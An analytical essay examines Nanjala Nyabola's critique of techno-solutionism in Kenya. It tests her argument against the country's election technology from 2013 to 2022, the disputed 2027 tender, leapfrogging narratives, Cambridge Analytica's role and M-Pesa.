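# Nanjala Nyabola's critique of techno-solutionism in African development and governance

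## What Nyabola argues that technology cannot fix

Nanjala Nyabola is a Kenyan writer, lawyer and political analyst who works on digital technology and politics, mostly in Kenya. She holds two master's degrees from Oxford, in African studies and forced migration, and a law degree from Harvard, according to *Nanjala Nyabola* (2025), a profile by CIPIT, a technology-law centre in Nairobi. Her first book, *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018), follows Kenya from the 2007 election to the 2017 one. Soulé and Toulmin's interview *Nanjala Nyabola*, from the COVID-19 pandemic, introduces her as director of Advox, the media network Global Voices' programme on digital rights (rights such as privacy and free expression, applied to digital technology). As she describes in *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy* (2024), she also brought language experts together to agree on Kiswahili versions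 of 52 digital-rights terms, because campaigners kept falling back on English for words like "surveillance". By August 2025 she had spent three years working on an African feminist philosophy for regulating digital technology, according to The Republic's *Who Do We Imagine AI Is Built By and Built For?* (2025).

Nyabola argues against techno-solutionism, the belief that people can solve social and political problems mainly by introducing technology. She connects it with an older idea, developmentalism, which holds that every society advances along one path towards the model of rich countries, helped by prescribed interventions. By her account, developmentalism dominated from the 1940s to the 1990s and still guides Kenyan policy, long after academics discredited it. Its followers have always expected some product to move a country along the path, and digital products now fill that role. This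 view leaves out politics and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions through staff, money, institutions and public trust.

### Kenya after 2007

Nyabola tests her argument on Kenya, starting with the December 2007 election, in which President Mwai Kibaki stood against Raila Odinga. Odinga led by more than a million votes early in the count. Some constituencies on both sides reported turnouts of 109 or 110 per cent. When the electoral commission declared Kibaki the winner, violence broke out that killed roughly 1,000 people and displaced many more, according to Conditio Humana's *Technology cannot replace trust in institutions*. The government banned live broadcasts, and Kenyans turned to blogs for news, including some that had never covered politics.

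Ushahidi came out of that crisis. It began as an idea in a blog post and quickly became a pioneering website that mapped the public's reports of violence. M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, had started earlier in 2007. The two successes did much to earn Kenya's promising technology industry the name "Silicon Savannah". Priyanka deSouza, who reviewed Nyabola's book for the London School of Economics, points out that, as a side effect, the government found it awkward to stifle the critics who gathered online because it wanted to look liberal and high-tech.

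Radio, an older technology, had helped prepare the violence. In *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics*, a recorded interview from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, Nyabola recalls that Kenya had gone from a single national broadcaster to 178 radio stations in many languages. Nearly four in five households had a radio. The regulator had far too little capacity to listen to all the stations, and some of them broadcast hate speech for years.

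### Two Kenyas and three limits

The book's title describes a conflict between what Nyabola calls two faces of one country. The digital face is the one foreign magazines show in photographs of a Maasai herder with a phone at his ear. It includes mobile money, online organising and the large sums that parties spend on internet campaigns. The analogue face belongs to those who resist change because they benefit from the current system, through corruption, manipulated elections and a hold on office that they do not intend to give up to a younger generation.

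The labels "digital" and "analogue" are a little loose. Jubilee, the party that won in 2017, spent $6 million on the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to local reports that Nyabola cites. This was highly digital campaigning, but its purpose was to keep the same people in office. "Analogue" therefore describes an interest in keeping power better than it describes a lack of technology.

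Nyabola put the consequences most bluntly in a 2019 talk at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. Her abstract, re:publica's *What Tech Can’t Fix*, starts from a World Bank report of that year, which credits technology with helping to "deliver effective public services". Against this she set three limits:

- Technology cannot unite a society that is determined to remain divided.
- It cannot clean up a system that the powerful would rather keep corrupt for profit.
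- It cannot build movements or fix social problems without offline momentum.

Nyabola's own evidence on division is mixed. In 2017 a campaign called "The Real Raila" used a video, Facebook pages and WhatsApp images to warn that Odinga would turn Kenya into a war zone, and its makers sent the material only to people who met certain criteria. Nyabola likens this to local-language radio, with each audience hearing only what suits it. But she also writes that social media "both reinforced and undermined ethnic identities in Kenya" (quoted in Duncan Green's *Book Review*, 2019). One reason she gives for the undermining is that foreigners built the platforms without Kenya's ethnic groups in mind, so strangers from different groups could meet there. The limit on what technology can fix therefore holds for a society bent on division, but it is less obvious that all of Kenya was such a society.

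The clearest Kenyan example of technology failing to fix a corrupted system is the 2017 presidential election, which the Supreme Court annulled despite its costly electronic equipment. Nyabola also distinguishes movements from the tools they use: "A hashtag is no more a movement than a pencil was".

### The argument in steps

Nyabola calls the book descriptive rather than prescriptive, according to Business Daily's *Kenya’s digital democracy against analogue politics*. She argues more from cases than by deduction. The steps below reconstruct her argument from the book, the talk and the interviews, in wording that is not hers.

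1. Some problems persist because powerful people gain from them.
2. Those people buy, run and oversee the technology that is supposed to solve the problem.
3. They can therefore disable it, ignore it or redirect it.
4. Without political change the problem stays, and the technology may add to their power.

The Kenyan press is a good example of a problem that some people gain from. Nyabola told DW Akademie in *Nanjala Nyabola* (2019) that the government is the largest advertiser in Kenyan media and withdraws its advertising after stories that are too critical, so editors censor themselves. Better publishing software would not reduce this self-censorship.

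In a 2019 talk at the University of Oxford, Nyabola gave a sharper example that did not involve technology. Before each election, international organisations arrive to train Kenyan women in campaigning. One woman told Nyabola she was tired of having her capacity built. Most of the harm to women's candidacies happens at the nomination stage, about four months before the vote, when women who want to stand face beatings, bribery and the theft of their certificates. The training addresses a lack of skill, when the obstacle is other people keeping women off the ballot.

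This argument can be made impossible to disprove. After any failure, one can say that somebody must have wanted it, and if a divided society does come together, one can say that it was never "determined" to stay apart. The argument has content only when one can name who gains, and how, before the tool arrives. Nyabola can do this for the press and the party nominations.

The same people control systems that the state buys for itself, such as election equipment, but they did not control Ushahidi, which no ministry ordered or ran. Social media falls in between, since American companies own the platforms and Kenyan politicians are at most large customers. The state has to work from outside, by taxing internet use or passing laws such as the Cybercrimes Act of 2018. In a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Digital Democracy delivers a powerful read on politics and social media*, Nyabola writes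 that officials have used that act largely to threaten bloggers and other critics.

The powerful can often disable, ignore or redirect a technology, but doing so has drawbacks that are sometimes serious enough to stop them. When Zimbabwe's government shut down the internet at the start of 2019, it cut off a currency that existed only as electronic bank transfers, and made its citizens poorer. Nyabola suspects that a similar dependence on online services is part of why Kenya had no shutdown in 2017. Ignoring a technology can also backfire. During the worst of the 2017 violence, activists used WhatsApp to document police going from door to door, and after that the police could not deny it.

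If all this holds in a given case, the problem will outlast the technology. That does not show that the technology adds to anyone's power, since it may simply be useless.

The argument is therefore strong where someone who gains from the failure has some control over the tool, but weak where the only obstacle is missing information or poor coordination. When gunmen attacked the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi in 2013, Kenyans coordinated emergency services over Twitter, and nobody who could have interfered wanted to delay the help. Nyabola mentions a local chief who calls public meetings through WhatsApp, and she has praised Kenya's digital vaccination record. The argument's four steps give no reason to object to tools like these.

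Many problems combine poor information with failing institutions. The book follows three cases of violence against women in remote areas, where social media spread the news and put the victims in touch with help. Nyabola thinks the cases would otherwise have disappeared into the courts. Better information did some good because publicity embarrassed the people in charge of the failing institution. *Colouring inside the Politically Personal*, in The Republic, notes that this works only if officials have a conscience.

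The four steps do not cover all of Nyabola's objections to techno-solutionism. She once worked in Madagascar on a project, funded by a large grant, to put savings clubs on mobile phones. Members of these clubs pay in each month, and one of them takes the pot. The system relied on text in a country with very low literacy. It was built in English and then translated into French, but its intended users wanted Malagasy. Nobody used it. The designers had not considered who the users would be. No politician profited from the failure and no official sabotaged the project, so a better designer could correct the fault without any change in who governs Madagascar.

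### A modest claim and a stronger one

Much of this writing mixes two claims that need different evidence. The modest claim is that technology alone cannot solve a political problem. A few well-chosen failures can support it, provided each had a political cause. The stronger claim is that technology often entrenches the people who already hold power. Because this is a claim about what usually happens, establishing it would require counting how often rulers gained and how often they lost.

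Nyabola has evidence that points towards the stronger claim. She told her Oxford audience that Cambridge Analytica surveyed 47,000 Kenyans in 2013 and used the answers to design a strategy for Jubilee, at a time when Kenya had no data protection law. This shows an intent to influence voters and money spent on doing so, but not that the strategy changed how people voted.

Later evidence on this point is better. Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* documents a coordinated campaign of technology-facilitated violence by the Kenyan authorities against the young people who led protests over corruption and new taxes between June 2024 and July 2025. But those protesters had organised online, and Amnesty presents the technology as both a means of taking part in politics and a weapon against those who do. The stronger claim is believable for Kenya, but even there these cases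 are not enough to establish "often".

The modest claim can seem too obvious to be worth making, since hardly anyone, asked directly, would say that an app can end corruption. Nyabola anticipated this objection. According to the abstract of the Berlin talk, her points "may seem banal" but need emphasis because optimism about technology increasingly outweighs well-founded scepticism in fields such as development and humanitarian work.

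That reply concerns the audience and doesn't change the argument's logic, which seems fair. Its strength depends on whether people in those fields really act as if the obvious were false. The World Bank's sentence is thin evidence, since one can believe that technology helps to deliver public services without believing that it is sufficient. The Madagascar project is better evidence, because a funder paid for a text-based service before anyone had established whether the users could read it. The claim about corruption is less banal than the general slogan. A buyer can apply it by asking, before signing a contract, who makes money from the present arrangement and whether they will run the new one.

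### Why this is not hostility to technology

Nyabola does not oppose technology. The same abstract ends with the hope of turning attention to what technology can fix. When DW Akademie asked her about technology that empowers people, she said she was always reluctant to put it that way. People use what is available, she said, and technology creates an opportunity "for both good and bad". She is also not fatalistic about those who hold power now. In Amnesty International's *Nanjala Nyabola über digitalen Kolonialismus* (2026), a German interview, she recalls that in 1955 the British government thought it would never leave Kenya, which became independent in 1963.

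Her account of Kenyan feminists best shows her attitude. In her view, politicians had captured the established women's organisations. The leader of the largest, Maendeleo ya Wanawake, said on television that she was a feminist only until she reached her own front door. More radical women, especially lesbians, had almost no place in newspapers or broadcasting. They found one another online and organised a march, under the hashtag #MyDressMyChoice, for women's right to go out in public without being harassed.

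Women faced more harassment than men on these platforms. In 2018 Kenya had only about a million Twitter users, largely urban and English-speaking, in a population of around 50 million. But these users were not isolated from the rest of the population, and Nyabola objects to people dismissing their politics as "middle class concerns", a phrase she heard at Oxford when she proposed to write about them.

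One of Nyabola's favourite examples is We Are 52%, a campaign named for women's share of the population. It started as a hashtag, and the women behind it went on to hold meetings and lobby the state over the constitutional rule that no more than two-thirds of a public body's members may be of the same gender. The internet helped them build the offline momentum that Nyabola asks for, but when she described the campaign in 2019, the legislature, the judiciary and the senior executive were all still breaking the rule.

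## Kenya's election technology as a test of the argument

Elections are a good test of Nyabola's argument because it is easy to identify who would gain from a bad count and who runs the equipment. The Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) runs Kenya's elections. The constitution makes it independent, but the president appoints its chair and commissioners with parliament's approval, and the Treasury and parliament approve its budget each year, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* (2018). A president seeking a second term therefore has some influence over the body that buys and operates the equipment.

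### Why Kenya bought the machines

After the violence that followed the 2007 vote, the Kriegler report on that election suggested technology could strengthen public confidence in results, according to The Carter Center's *Preliminary Report* (2022). Political parties pressed for a fingerprint register of voters, and the new IEBC replaced the old commission.

Kenya's first digital election, in 2013, went badly. *Digital Dilemmas*, a comparative study by Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis that draws mainly on Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda, cites an estimate of $120 million for the equipment alone. Fingerprint registration worked fairly well. On election day, the kits for identifying voters failed at some point in more than half of the polling stations, and staff went back to printed registers, which differed slightly from one another. The system for sending results multiplied the number of rejected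 ballots by eight, and nobody has explained why. It then stalled because a server could not handle the volume of data. The IEBC fell back on its manual count, and the Supreme Court upheld the result.

The opposition concluded that Kenya needed better machines. It demanded electronic voter identification with no manual back-up. Parliament wrote this into law in 2016, then reversed it at the ruling party's insistence. For the 2017 election, the IEBC bought new equipment from the French company OT-Morpho without a competitive tender. This equipment, the Kenya Integrated Elections Management System (KIEMS), is a tablet that identifies voters and sends results.

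### How the 2017 system should have worked

1. **Registration.** Before the election, the IEBC recorded each voter's fingerprints and personal details. The register had 19.6 million names.
2. **Identification.** At the polling station, an official checked the voter's fingerprint on the tablet. If it found no match, the official could search by the voter's identity details.
3. **Counting.** Voters marked paper ballots. Staff counted them by hand in front of the parties' agents, wrote the presidential totals on a paper form, 34A, gave the agents copies and posted one outside.
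4. **Transmission.** The presiding officer typed the totals into the tablet, scanned the form, and sent the numbers and the image together to the constituency and national tallying centres.
5. **Tallying.** Officials in each of the 290 constituencies added up the 34A forms on a form 34B. The national centre checked these against the scanned 34A forms and combined them, and the IEBC's chair declared the winner.
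6. **Publication.** The IEBC put the forms on a public website, as the law required.

Paper remained the legal record, and a Court of Appeal ruling in June 2017 made the count at the polling station final. The tablet was used only to show that nobody had changed the figures on the way to Nairobi, not to count votes. Every result existed as a paper form, an image and a typed number, so comparing the three would reveal a change to any one of them.

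### Nyabola's account and the official findings

In *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics*, Nyabola calls the 2017 election a story of "politics and technology promising great things and completely failing to deliver". The August vote cost $28 per head by some estimates, which would make it the most expensive in African history, and the October rerun cost another $12 million. Nyabola attributes a big part of the bill to information technology, which looks doubtful. Even if "per head" means per registered voter, the total is about $550 million, while Cheeseman and colleagues put the new tablet system at a little over €40 million. The tablets alone therefore cannot explain most of the cost, though training and support would add to the technology bill, and the EU mission agrees that technology contractors made the election significantly more expensive.

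Nyabola counts 40,883 tablets, which matches the number of polling stations in the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), at one tablet per station.

Officials reject a ballot if, for example, the voter has ticked two boxes. Nyabola watched the IEBC's live display during the count and saw the national total of rejected votes reach 400,454, but the verified result had about 81,000. In court the IEBC disowned the display, calling its numbers mere "statistics", and Nyabola concludes that the figures "had nothing to do with the vote".

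The EU mission attributed most of the gap to a data-entry error. At 677 polling stations, staff had typed the number of registered voters into the box for rejected ballots, which added 289,968 nonexistent ballots to the display. The software refused an entry if the valid votes exceeded the number of registered voters, but it did not apply the same check to valid and rejected votes combined. By the mission's count, the display ended at 406,249 rejected ballots. Removing the false entries leaves about 116,000, some 35,000 more than the verified figure. The candidates' totals on the display differed little from the declared ones. Nyabola is right that the display was wrong about rejected votes, but the claim that it had nothing to do with the vote is overstated.

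The IEBC's defence was still weak. Its lawyers explained that an officer typed the figures from form 34A and then scanned the same form. The judges could not see why the typed figures and the scanned form should then differ. The typed figures were meant to provide a check, and by calling them "statistics" the IEBC abandoned that check just when it had revealed a discrepancy.

On 1 September the court annulled the election by four votes to two. It faulted the handling of results after polling stations had counted the votes, but not registration, identification, voting or the count itself. It did not find that President Uhuru Kenyatta, who led Raila Odinga by 1.44 million votes, had lost. When its chair declared Kenyatta the winner on 11 August, the IEBC admitted that it had no results from 11,883 polling stations. Four days later it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 stations, representing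 up to 3.5 million votes, more than twice Kenyatta's lead.

In *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, Ndungu (2017), one of the two dissenting judges, objected that the parties' agents had agreed on the counts at the polling stations and that nobody had challenged those counts. The majority thought this irrelevant because the constitution requires a result that people can verify.

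Nyabola and the observers disagree most about the October rerun. She describes it as "even worse", with no results from the tablets and no electronic transmission, only copies of forms on a website. According to the EU mission, the tablets did send scanned forms, but not typed numbers, because a court had put more candidates on the ballot and there was no time to reconfigure them. The tablets identified 96.2 per cent of voters by fingerprint, and the IEBC published data and forms promptly.

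Politically, however, the rerun was far worse. Roselyn Akombe, an IEBC commissioner, resigned and left the country after death threats. Odinga withdrew, his supporters blocked voting in 25 constituencies, turnout fell from 79.5 to 38 per cent, and Kenyatta won with 98 per cent of the vote. Transmission improved, but the election lost its legitimacy for a large part of the country. This supports Nyabola's argument better than the claim that the machinery failed twice.

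### Faulty equipment and official choices

Some of the August failures were technical, including the missing check on rejected ballots and a setting that let officers with a weak signal send the typed numbers without the scanned form, as some did. Better software would have prevented both. Testing under field conditions might have revealed them, but the IEBC's public trial, six days before the vote, used only 47 locations.

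The IEBC also blamed the mobile network. Two days before the election, it announced that some 11,000 polling stations had no 3G or 4G coverage. The judges refused to count this as a failure of technology. The rules required the IEBC to publish network coverage 45 days ahead, and an officer without a signal only had to press "submit" and travel to a place that had one. Many of the stations were in counties with fairly good roads, where the judges thought the trip would take a few hours at most.

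Other failures were plainly choices. The chair declared a winner without the missing forms, though nothing in the software stopped him from waiting for them. The IEBC also withheld much of what the court ordered it to open. It handed over server logs on a hard disk whose source it would not disclose, and the partial live access it gave came too late and did not show the logs. The court inferred from this disobedience that somebody had broken into the system, officials had interfered with the data, or the IEBC had bungled the transmission and would not admit it, but the judges did not decide which. The EU mission examined the logs that the opposition offered as proof of hacking and concluded that they did not prove it.

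The people in charge of the system ignored the parts of it that would have let others check their work, much as Nyabola's argument predicts. Nyabola also argues that powerful people do this because they gain from it, but the evidence for that is weaker. The mission sampled 1,558 polling-station forms and found signs of arithmetical anomalies in 2.3 per cent and altered figures in 3 per cent, with no pattern that favoured either candidate. It reads the judgment as finding institutional failure without individual criminal intent. However, both Akombe and the IEBC's chair complained before the rerun that political interference was blocking reform. Chris Msando, a senior IEBC technology manager, was murdered about a week before the August vote, and Cheeseman and colleagues list his murder among the unexplained events that destroyed the election's credibility. Incompetence and fear of exposure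 could account for much of what happened in August without any plan to keep Kenyatta in office.

### Who could check the forms

After the October vote, people posted photographs of result forms on Twitter and Facebook and said that officials had altered them to inflate the tally. The IEBC had put its own copies online, so anyone could compare the two. People could share their photographs without relying on a system that a ministry had to buy or a commissioner could switch off.

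But a citizen's photograph of a form proves little until it can be compared with the official version, and the IEBC decided when to publish that. In August it published the constituency forms two days before the deadline for challenging the result, and the last polling-station forms a week after it. Even then, about a quarter of the polling-station forms in the EU sample were at best partly readable.

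Checking also depends on party agents being present at polling stations. In August the EU observers saw agents of Kenyatta's Jubilee party in 76 per cent of the polling stations they visited and agents of Odinga's alliance in only 45 per cent. Cheeseman and colleagues argue that a hidden drawback of election technology is that opposition parties that trust the machines put less effort into placing agents. The observers' figures fit that explanation, though a shortage of money would produce the same gap. In October the opposition's boycott left many stations with no rival agents, so nobody from the other side was there to dispute a form before it was sent.

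The platforms that carried the photographs also spread distractions. Nyabola told IDS about "Githeri Man", a voter photographed eating githeri, a dish of maize and beans, from a bag while queuing to vote in August. The picture became a national craze and the man received a state honour. Nyabola presents it as an example of governments starting or encouraging harmless topics to draw attention away from bad news, in this case questions about ballot stuffing and Msando's murder. It may equally have been an ordinary joke that suited the government.

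### The 2022 election

The 2022 election is the best evidence against a pessimistic view of Kenya's election technology. The IEBC opened a public website that showed the scanned form from each polling station as it arrived. According to the Carter Center, which sent four analysts to study the technology, 97.71 per cent of the forms were online within 24 hours of the polls closing. The IEBC reused about 41,000 tablets from 2017, added 14,100 new ones, and used software from a different company, Smartmatic. Staff had to use the printed register at 238 of more than 46,000 stations because of equipment or logistical failures.

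William Ruto beat Odinga by only 233,211 votes, and Odinga's court challenge centred on alleged manipulation of the technology. Neither an independent investigation nor the court's own inquiries supported his team's claim that the forms online differed from those the polling stations had sent. The judges found that some of the computer logs offered as evidence came from 2017 or were forgeries. They upheld Ruto's election unanimously, and the country stayed peaceful.

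The Carter Center credits the website with making the process more transparent and easier to verify, and reports that civil society groups welcomed it. This does not show that ordinary voters trusted the result more. Odinga's running mate said that respecting the ruling was not the same as conceding, and four of the IEBC's own commissioners denounced parts of the tallying as "opaque". In an earlier public trial, 59 per cent of the polling stations had failed to send their results.

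The website also couldn't reveal miscounts inside a polling station, only changes made to the results after they left it. To detect miscounts, the Carter Center recommends checking the paper ballots. It calculates that a random sample of 909 ballots would have been enough for 99.9 per cent certainty that the announced result was right.

### Does 2022 count for or against Nyabola?

The 2022 election could be taken to refute the argument. A weak and divided commission, using mostly old tablets, let anyone with an internet connection check a very close result. The outgoing president, Kenyatta, had backed Odinga, who lost. If powerful people can disable or redirect technology that threatens them, we would expect them to have done so in this election.

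The opposing argument is that openness was a political decision. The tablets could scan forms in 2017, and the law already required the IEBC to publish them. The main change was that officials published them promptly, after a court had shown that it would annul an election over the matter. As early as October 2017, the EU mission observed that the ruling appeared to have improved transmission and publication.

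The second reading is more persuasive, but it is too easy to make, since one could credit politics with any election that went well. Nyabola's modest claim still holds after the 2022 election, because the website depended on a law, a court and willing officials. The stronger claim, about entrenching the powerful, holds up less well, because the website helped confirm the defeat of the sitting president's candidate.

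The contrast with 2017 is also less sharp than it looks. The day after the August 2017 vote, the IEBC had about 30,000 of the 40,883 scanned forms online, or 73 per cent. Better networks and satellite links could explain part of the rise to nearly 98 per cent. The IEBC's internal records would help to show whether staff in 2017 held back forms they already had or were still waiting for them to arrive. The obstacle was political if staff held forms back, but better equipment explains more of the improvement if the forms had not arrived.

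An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Observers could choose polling stations at random, warn the officers there that somebody would photograph their form and compare it with the published version, and then count the altered forms at those stations and at the others. If the warning reduced tampering even though the electoral commission had not been reformed, the tool would have an effect of its own. If officials simply moved the tampering to a stage that the photographs did not cover, Nyabola's argument would be stronger.

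So far, the comparative evidence is at the country level. Cheeseman and colleagues find that digital systems bring the largest gains where democracy is stronger and the electoral commission more independent, so the systems help least where they are most needed. The study mainly compares Kenya and Ghana. Ghana's fingerprint machines performed badly in 2012 and failed more often at polling stations without observers. Its respected commission then improved training and procedures, partly under pressure from the courts, and the 2016 election had far fewer problems. Kenya's first attempt also went badly, and its second election with the technology was annulled.

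The study compares two countries that differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of an independent commission. It also predates Kenya's 2022 election, which does not fit its argument well. Kenya's commission did not look much stronger by then. It had no full set of commissioners until March of that year, parliament funded it late, and none of the commissioners had a background in technology. But Kenya's Supreme Court had already annulled one presidential election. Useful technology may therefore depend on a political institution that can punish the people who run the technology, even when those people are no better than before.

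The stronger claim has some support elsewhere. In Mozambique in 2014, the government sent poor equipment and badly trained teams to register voters in opposition areas, so the technology itself suppressed registration. Nigeria's 2015 election is evidence against the claim. Many machines malfunctioned, but Commonwealth observers thought biometric voter cards had made the election more honest, and power changed hands peacefully.

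### Preparations for 2027

Kenya votes again on 10 August 2027, and the dispute over the technology has already begun. In August 2026, *IEBC accused of backing South Korean firm in election tech bid* (Muthoni, 2026) reported that a Kenyan company had accused the IEBC of writing its specifications to fit one bidder, Miru Systems. The IEBC reissued the tender in September. *Kenya Election Tender Bids Range to US$172M* (Diarra, 2026) reported six bids ranging from $11.5 million to $171.8 million, so the bidders almost certainly were not pricing the same thing.

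Miru won the tender. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that on 3 December a coalition led by David Maraga, chief justice when the court annulled the 2017 election, threatened to sue. The coalition wants to know why the award notices give a price of KSh1.12 billion when Miru reportedly bid KSh14 billion. It accuses the IEBC of withholding the needs analysis and the system's design documents, and objects to a central server at the national tallying centre, which it fears could undermine the finality of local counts. It also wants independent auditors to have access to the source code from the start.

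These are allegations, and the IEBC has not finished the process. Thiong'o reports in *IEBC under pressure as opposition, civil society challenge Miru Systems tender* that the commission's chair, Erastus Ethekon, told senators it was too early to discuss a particular company because a 14-day review window was still open. But the commissioners disagree about the award. Gachane reports in *IEBC commissioners divided as Miru Systems wins election technology tender* that a meeting at which Ethekon was to explain it did not take place for lack of a quorum.

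## Innovation, leapfrogging and who gains from them

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of development by adopting a newer technology, as when a country goes straight to mobile phones without building landlines. Nyabola told The Republic in August 2025 that accounts of leapfrogging too often treat technology in Africa as "agentic in itself", as if it acted on its own. She calls leapfrogging a "magic wand" that supposedly solves problems without Africans' participation.

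The story of Kenya's leap to mobile internet can leave out the earlier conflict over who could provide internet access. According to the magazine Logic, the state telephone monopoly took out a full-page advertisement in 1995 warning that selling internet access was illegal. When several internet providers linked their networks through a shared exchange point in 2000, the regulator sent officers to unplug it. Over the next year the providers persuaded the regulator, arguing that a monopoly that could not maintain its own lines should not block alternatives. They had their licence by 2002, just as the first mobile internet technology arrived.

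Some technology enthusiasts also emphasise the role of people. In *Africa's AI Crossroads* (2026), Raikundalia, a former director of the British government's UK-Kenya Tech Hub, describes how Kenyan officials gave up on a 23-nation plan for an undersea cable, negotiated their own with the Emirati company Etisalat, and landed it in Mombasa in 2009. The price of bandwidth fell from $3,500 to about $400 per megabyte a month. But Raikundalia lists M-Pesa among the things that followed, although it started two years before the cable. This is close to the habit Nyabola criticises of crediting equipment for what people did without it.

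Nyabola's emphasis on choice applies to bad outcomes too, as she accepts when she asks where African agency is "for good or for bad". If Kenyans deserve credit for the internet exchange point, Kenyan politicians and companies also share responsibility for deals that mostly enrich foreigners.

### Development without a destination

In *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, Nyabola draws on the scholar Arif Dirlik to explain why people put such faith in digital products. Dirlik compares developmentalism to what Marx called commodity fetishism, the habit of crediting goods with powers that come from relations between people. Nyabola sees the same habit in the belief that a product, nowadays a digital one, can move a country along the path to development.

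In Nyabola's view, nobody has said what a developed Kenya would look like. Daniel arap Moi, Kenya's president in the 1980s, made nation-building and development the goals of his governing philosophy but defined only nation-building. She considers the question still unanswered after Kenya Vision 2030, a government strategy launched in 2008 that promises a "newly industrialising middle-income country" with a high quality of life and relies on digital services to help deliver it.

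That is a little too strong, because anyone can check whether a country has reached middle income. Her better point comes from the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who objected to reducing a society's aspirations to its economic form. An income target doesn't specify who should share the income.

How successful digital finance looks depends heavily on the goal. According to the *2024 FinAcess Household Survey Report* (2024) from KNBS, Kenya's statistics bureau, digital technology helped raise the share of adults with access to formal financial services from 83.7 per cent in 2021 to 84.8 per cent in 2024. In *Loan defaulting on rise, report* (2024), Wangari reported that the same survey found 81.7 per cent of Kenyans "financially unhealthy", meaning that they struggled to manage daily expenses and invest for the future. Digital finance may have had nothing to do with that. But a government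 that counts accounts will think it has far less left to do than one that counts households able to cope.

### Who paid for the Silicon Savannah

Pollio (2024), in *The Impact of a Californian Ideology in Africa*, traces the Californian history of the word "leapfrog" to the futurologist Alvin Toffler, who argued that communications technology would let poor countries skip industrialisation. By the 2000s the World Bank could no longer defend its old programme of privatisation and spending cuts, and development agencies turned to entrepreneurs instead. In 2017 the bank launched a training scheme for African startups, copied from the Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator.

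Foreign money also paid for much of Kenya's technology industry. Logic reports that American philanthropists were the main funders of Ushahidi and of iHub, the Nairobi technology hub that Ushahidi's team started, and that British aid financed the design of M-Pesa. It also cites a study by the investment organisation Village Capital, which found that 72 per cent of startup investment in East Africa in 2015-16 went to three solar companies: M-Kopa, Off-Grid Electric and Angaza. Off-Grid Electric was founded by Westerners, M-Kopa was co-founded by a British pioneer of M-Pesa, and Angaza was based in San Francisco. Young founders at a Nairobi technology conference, meanwhile, were asking for around $10,000 each.

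These figures show whom investors trusted, but not that Kenyans lost anything. Logic itself points out that the 72 per cent was not crowding out other capital, since African investors had safer and more lucrative options, chiefly urban property. The philanthropists behind Ushahidi gave grants, so they made no profit and gained at most some influence over what got built.

In her 2024 paper, Nyabola objects that Kenya must stay open to foreign investment while rich countries treat migrants and goods from poorer ones as an invasion. Her objection cannot be to foreign money itself, because a Stanford grant paid for her own Kiswahili project.

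### What Cambridge Analytica sold

An outsider's gain is easier to see in Cambridge Analytica's work for the Jubilee party, which reportedly paid the firm $6 million. When the IDS interviewer said this had bought ten days' work, Nyabola repeated the phrase. The evidence for the price is thin. Her essay *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death* (2018) credits the figure to the charity Privacy International, as does the BBC, which adds that the firm refused to comment on reports that Jubilee had hired it. The ten days are probably wrong, since a text posted to the mailing list of KICTANet (2017), a Kenyan technology-policy network, gives the same reported sum for a three-month contract.

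Nyabola compared the fee with a local estimate that a presidential candidate spends $5 million on an entire campaign. If both numbers are right, Jubilee paid one contractor more than a whole campaign normally costs. A ruling party might spend that much, but the comparison is also a reason to be cautious about both numbers.

The evidence on what the money achieved comes mostly from people with an interest in exaggerating or playing down Cambridge Analytica's work. An undercover recording caught Mark Turnbull, a managing director at the firm, boasting that "we staged the whole thing". Jubilee's vice-chairman said the firm's affiliate had basically done branding, according to Africanews' *Kenya's ruling party says it hired Cambridge Analytica affiliate for branding* (2018). The Conversation's *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa* calls the firm's impact "massively exaggerated"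 and attributes the exaggeration to the firm's own claims. In *The big Cambridge Analytica lie in Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections*, a columnist for Kenya's Nation doubts that the "Real Raila" video changed many minds. Nyabola writes that such companies are "a dime a dozen" and that several worked on the election, which makes it even harder to credit the result to one of them.

But the firm gained from the work whether or not it changed the result, because it earned its fee and got a case study for its website. Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017) quotes the firm's description of its 2013 strategy, based on voters' "needs (jobs) and fears (tribal violence)". Nyabola says the firm tried out tactics in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa before using them in Britain and the United States. Kenyans and Nigerians faced the danger, in places where, she says, political tension can escalate quickly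 and kill people.

### Digital colonialism and the border

According to the law firm Leigh Day, Nyabola has called Cambridge Analytica's activities an example of digital colonialism. The term expresses the charge that foreign companies extract data and value from poorer countries on terms those countries do not control, much as colonial powers once extracted raw materials.

Nyabola (2023), in *Sovereign Identity Crisis*, takes up Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's version of the idea, which asks whether people, rather than their country, control the terms on which their data are used. Jubilee, the Kenyan party that hired Cambridge Analytica, had some say over what the British firm did with Kenyan data, but voters had almost none. The case therefore fits a charge about individuals' control better than one about countries' control, and that charge applies to the party as well as the firm.

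The essay applies this thinking to borders, where Nyabola sees the widest gaps in power. An asylum seeker, for instance, can hardly refuse to be fingerprinted. She argues that border policies built on confinement extend the state's power over especially vulnerable people and push it toward conflict with accepted ideas of statehood and international cooperation.

At a border, a state collects the data, and no company has to profit. Calling this "colonialism" captures the coercion well but leaves it less clear who gains. "Coloniality", a term Nyabola also uses, fits the border better because it means the survival of colonial patterns of power after colonial rule has ended, whether or not anyone makes money.

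### M-Pesa as a test

M-Pesa is evidence against the view that foreign-backed technology mainly serves foreigners. In 2000 the British government funded a project that awarded £1 million to the British company Vodafone, and within ten years of M-Pesa's launch in 2007, 96 per cent of Kenyan households included a user. The designers had expected it to specialise in small loans, but customers mostly wanted to send money to one another, so it became a money-transfer service. This is a good example of the African choices that Nyabola says innovation stories omit.

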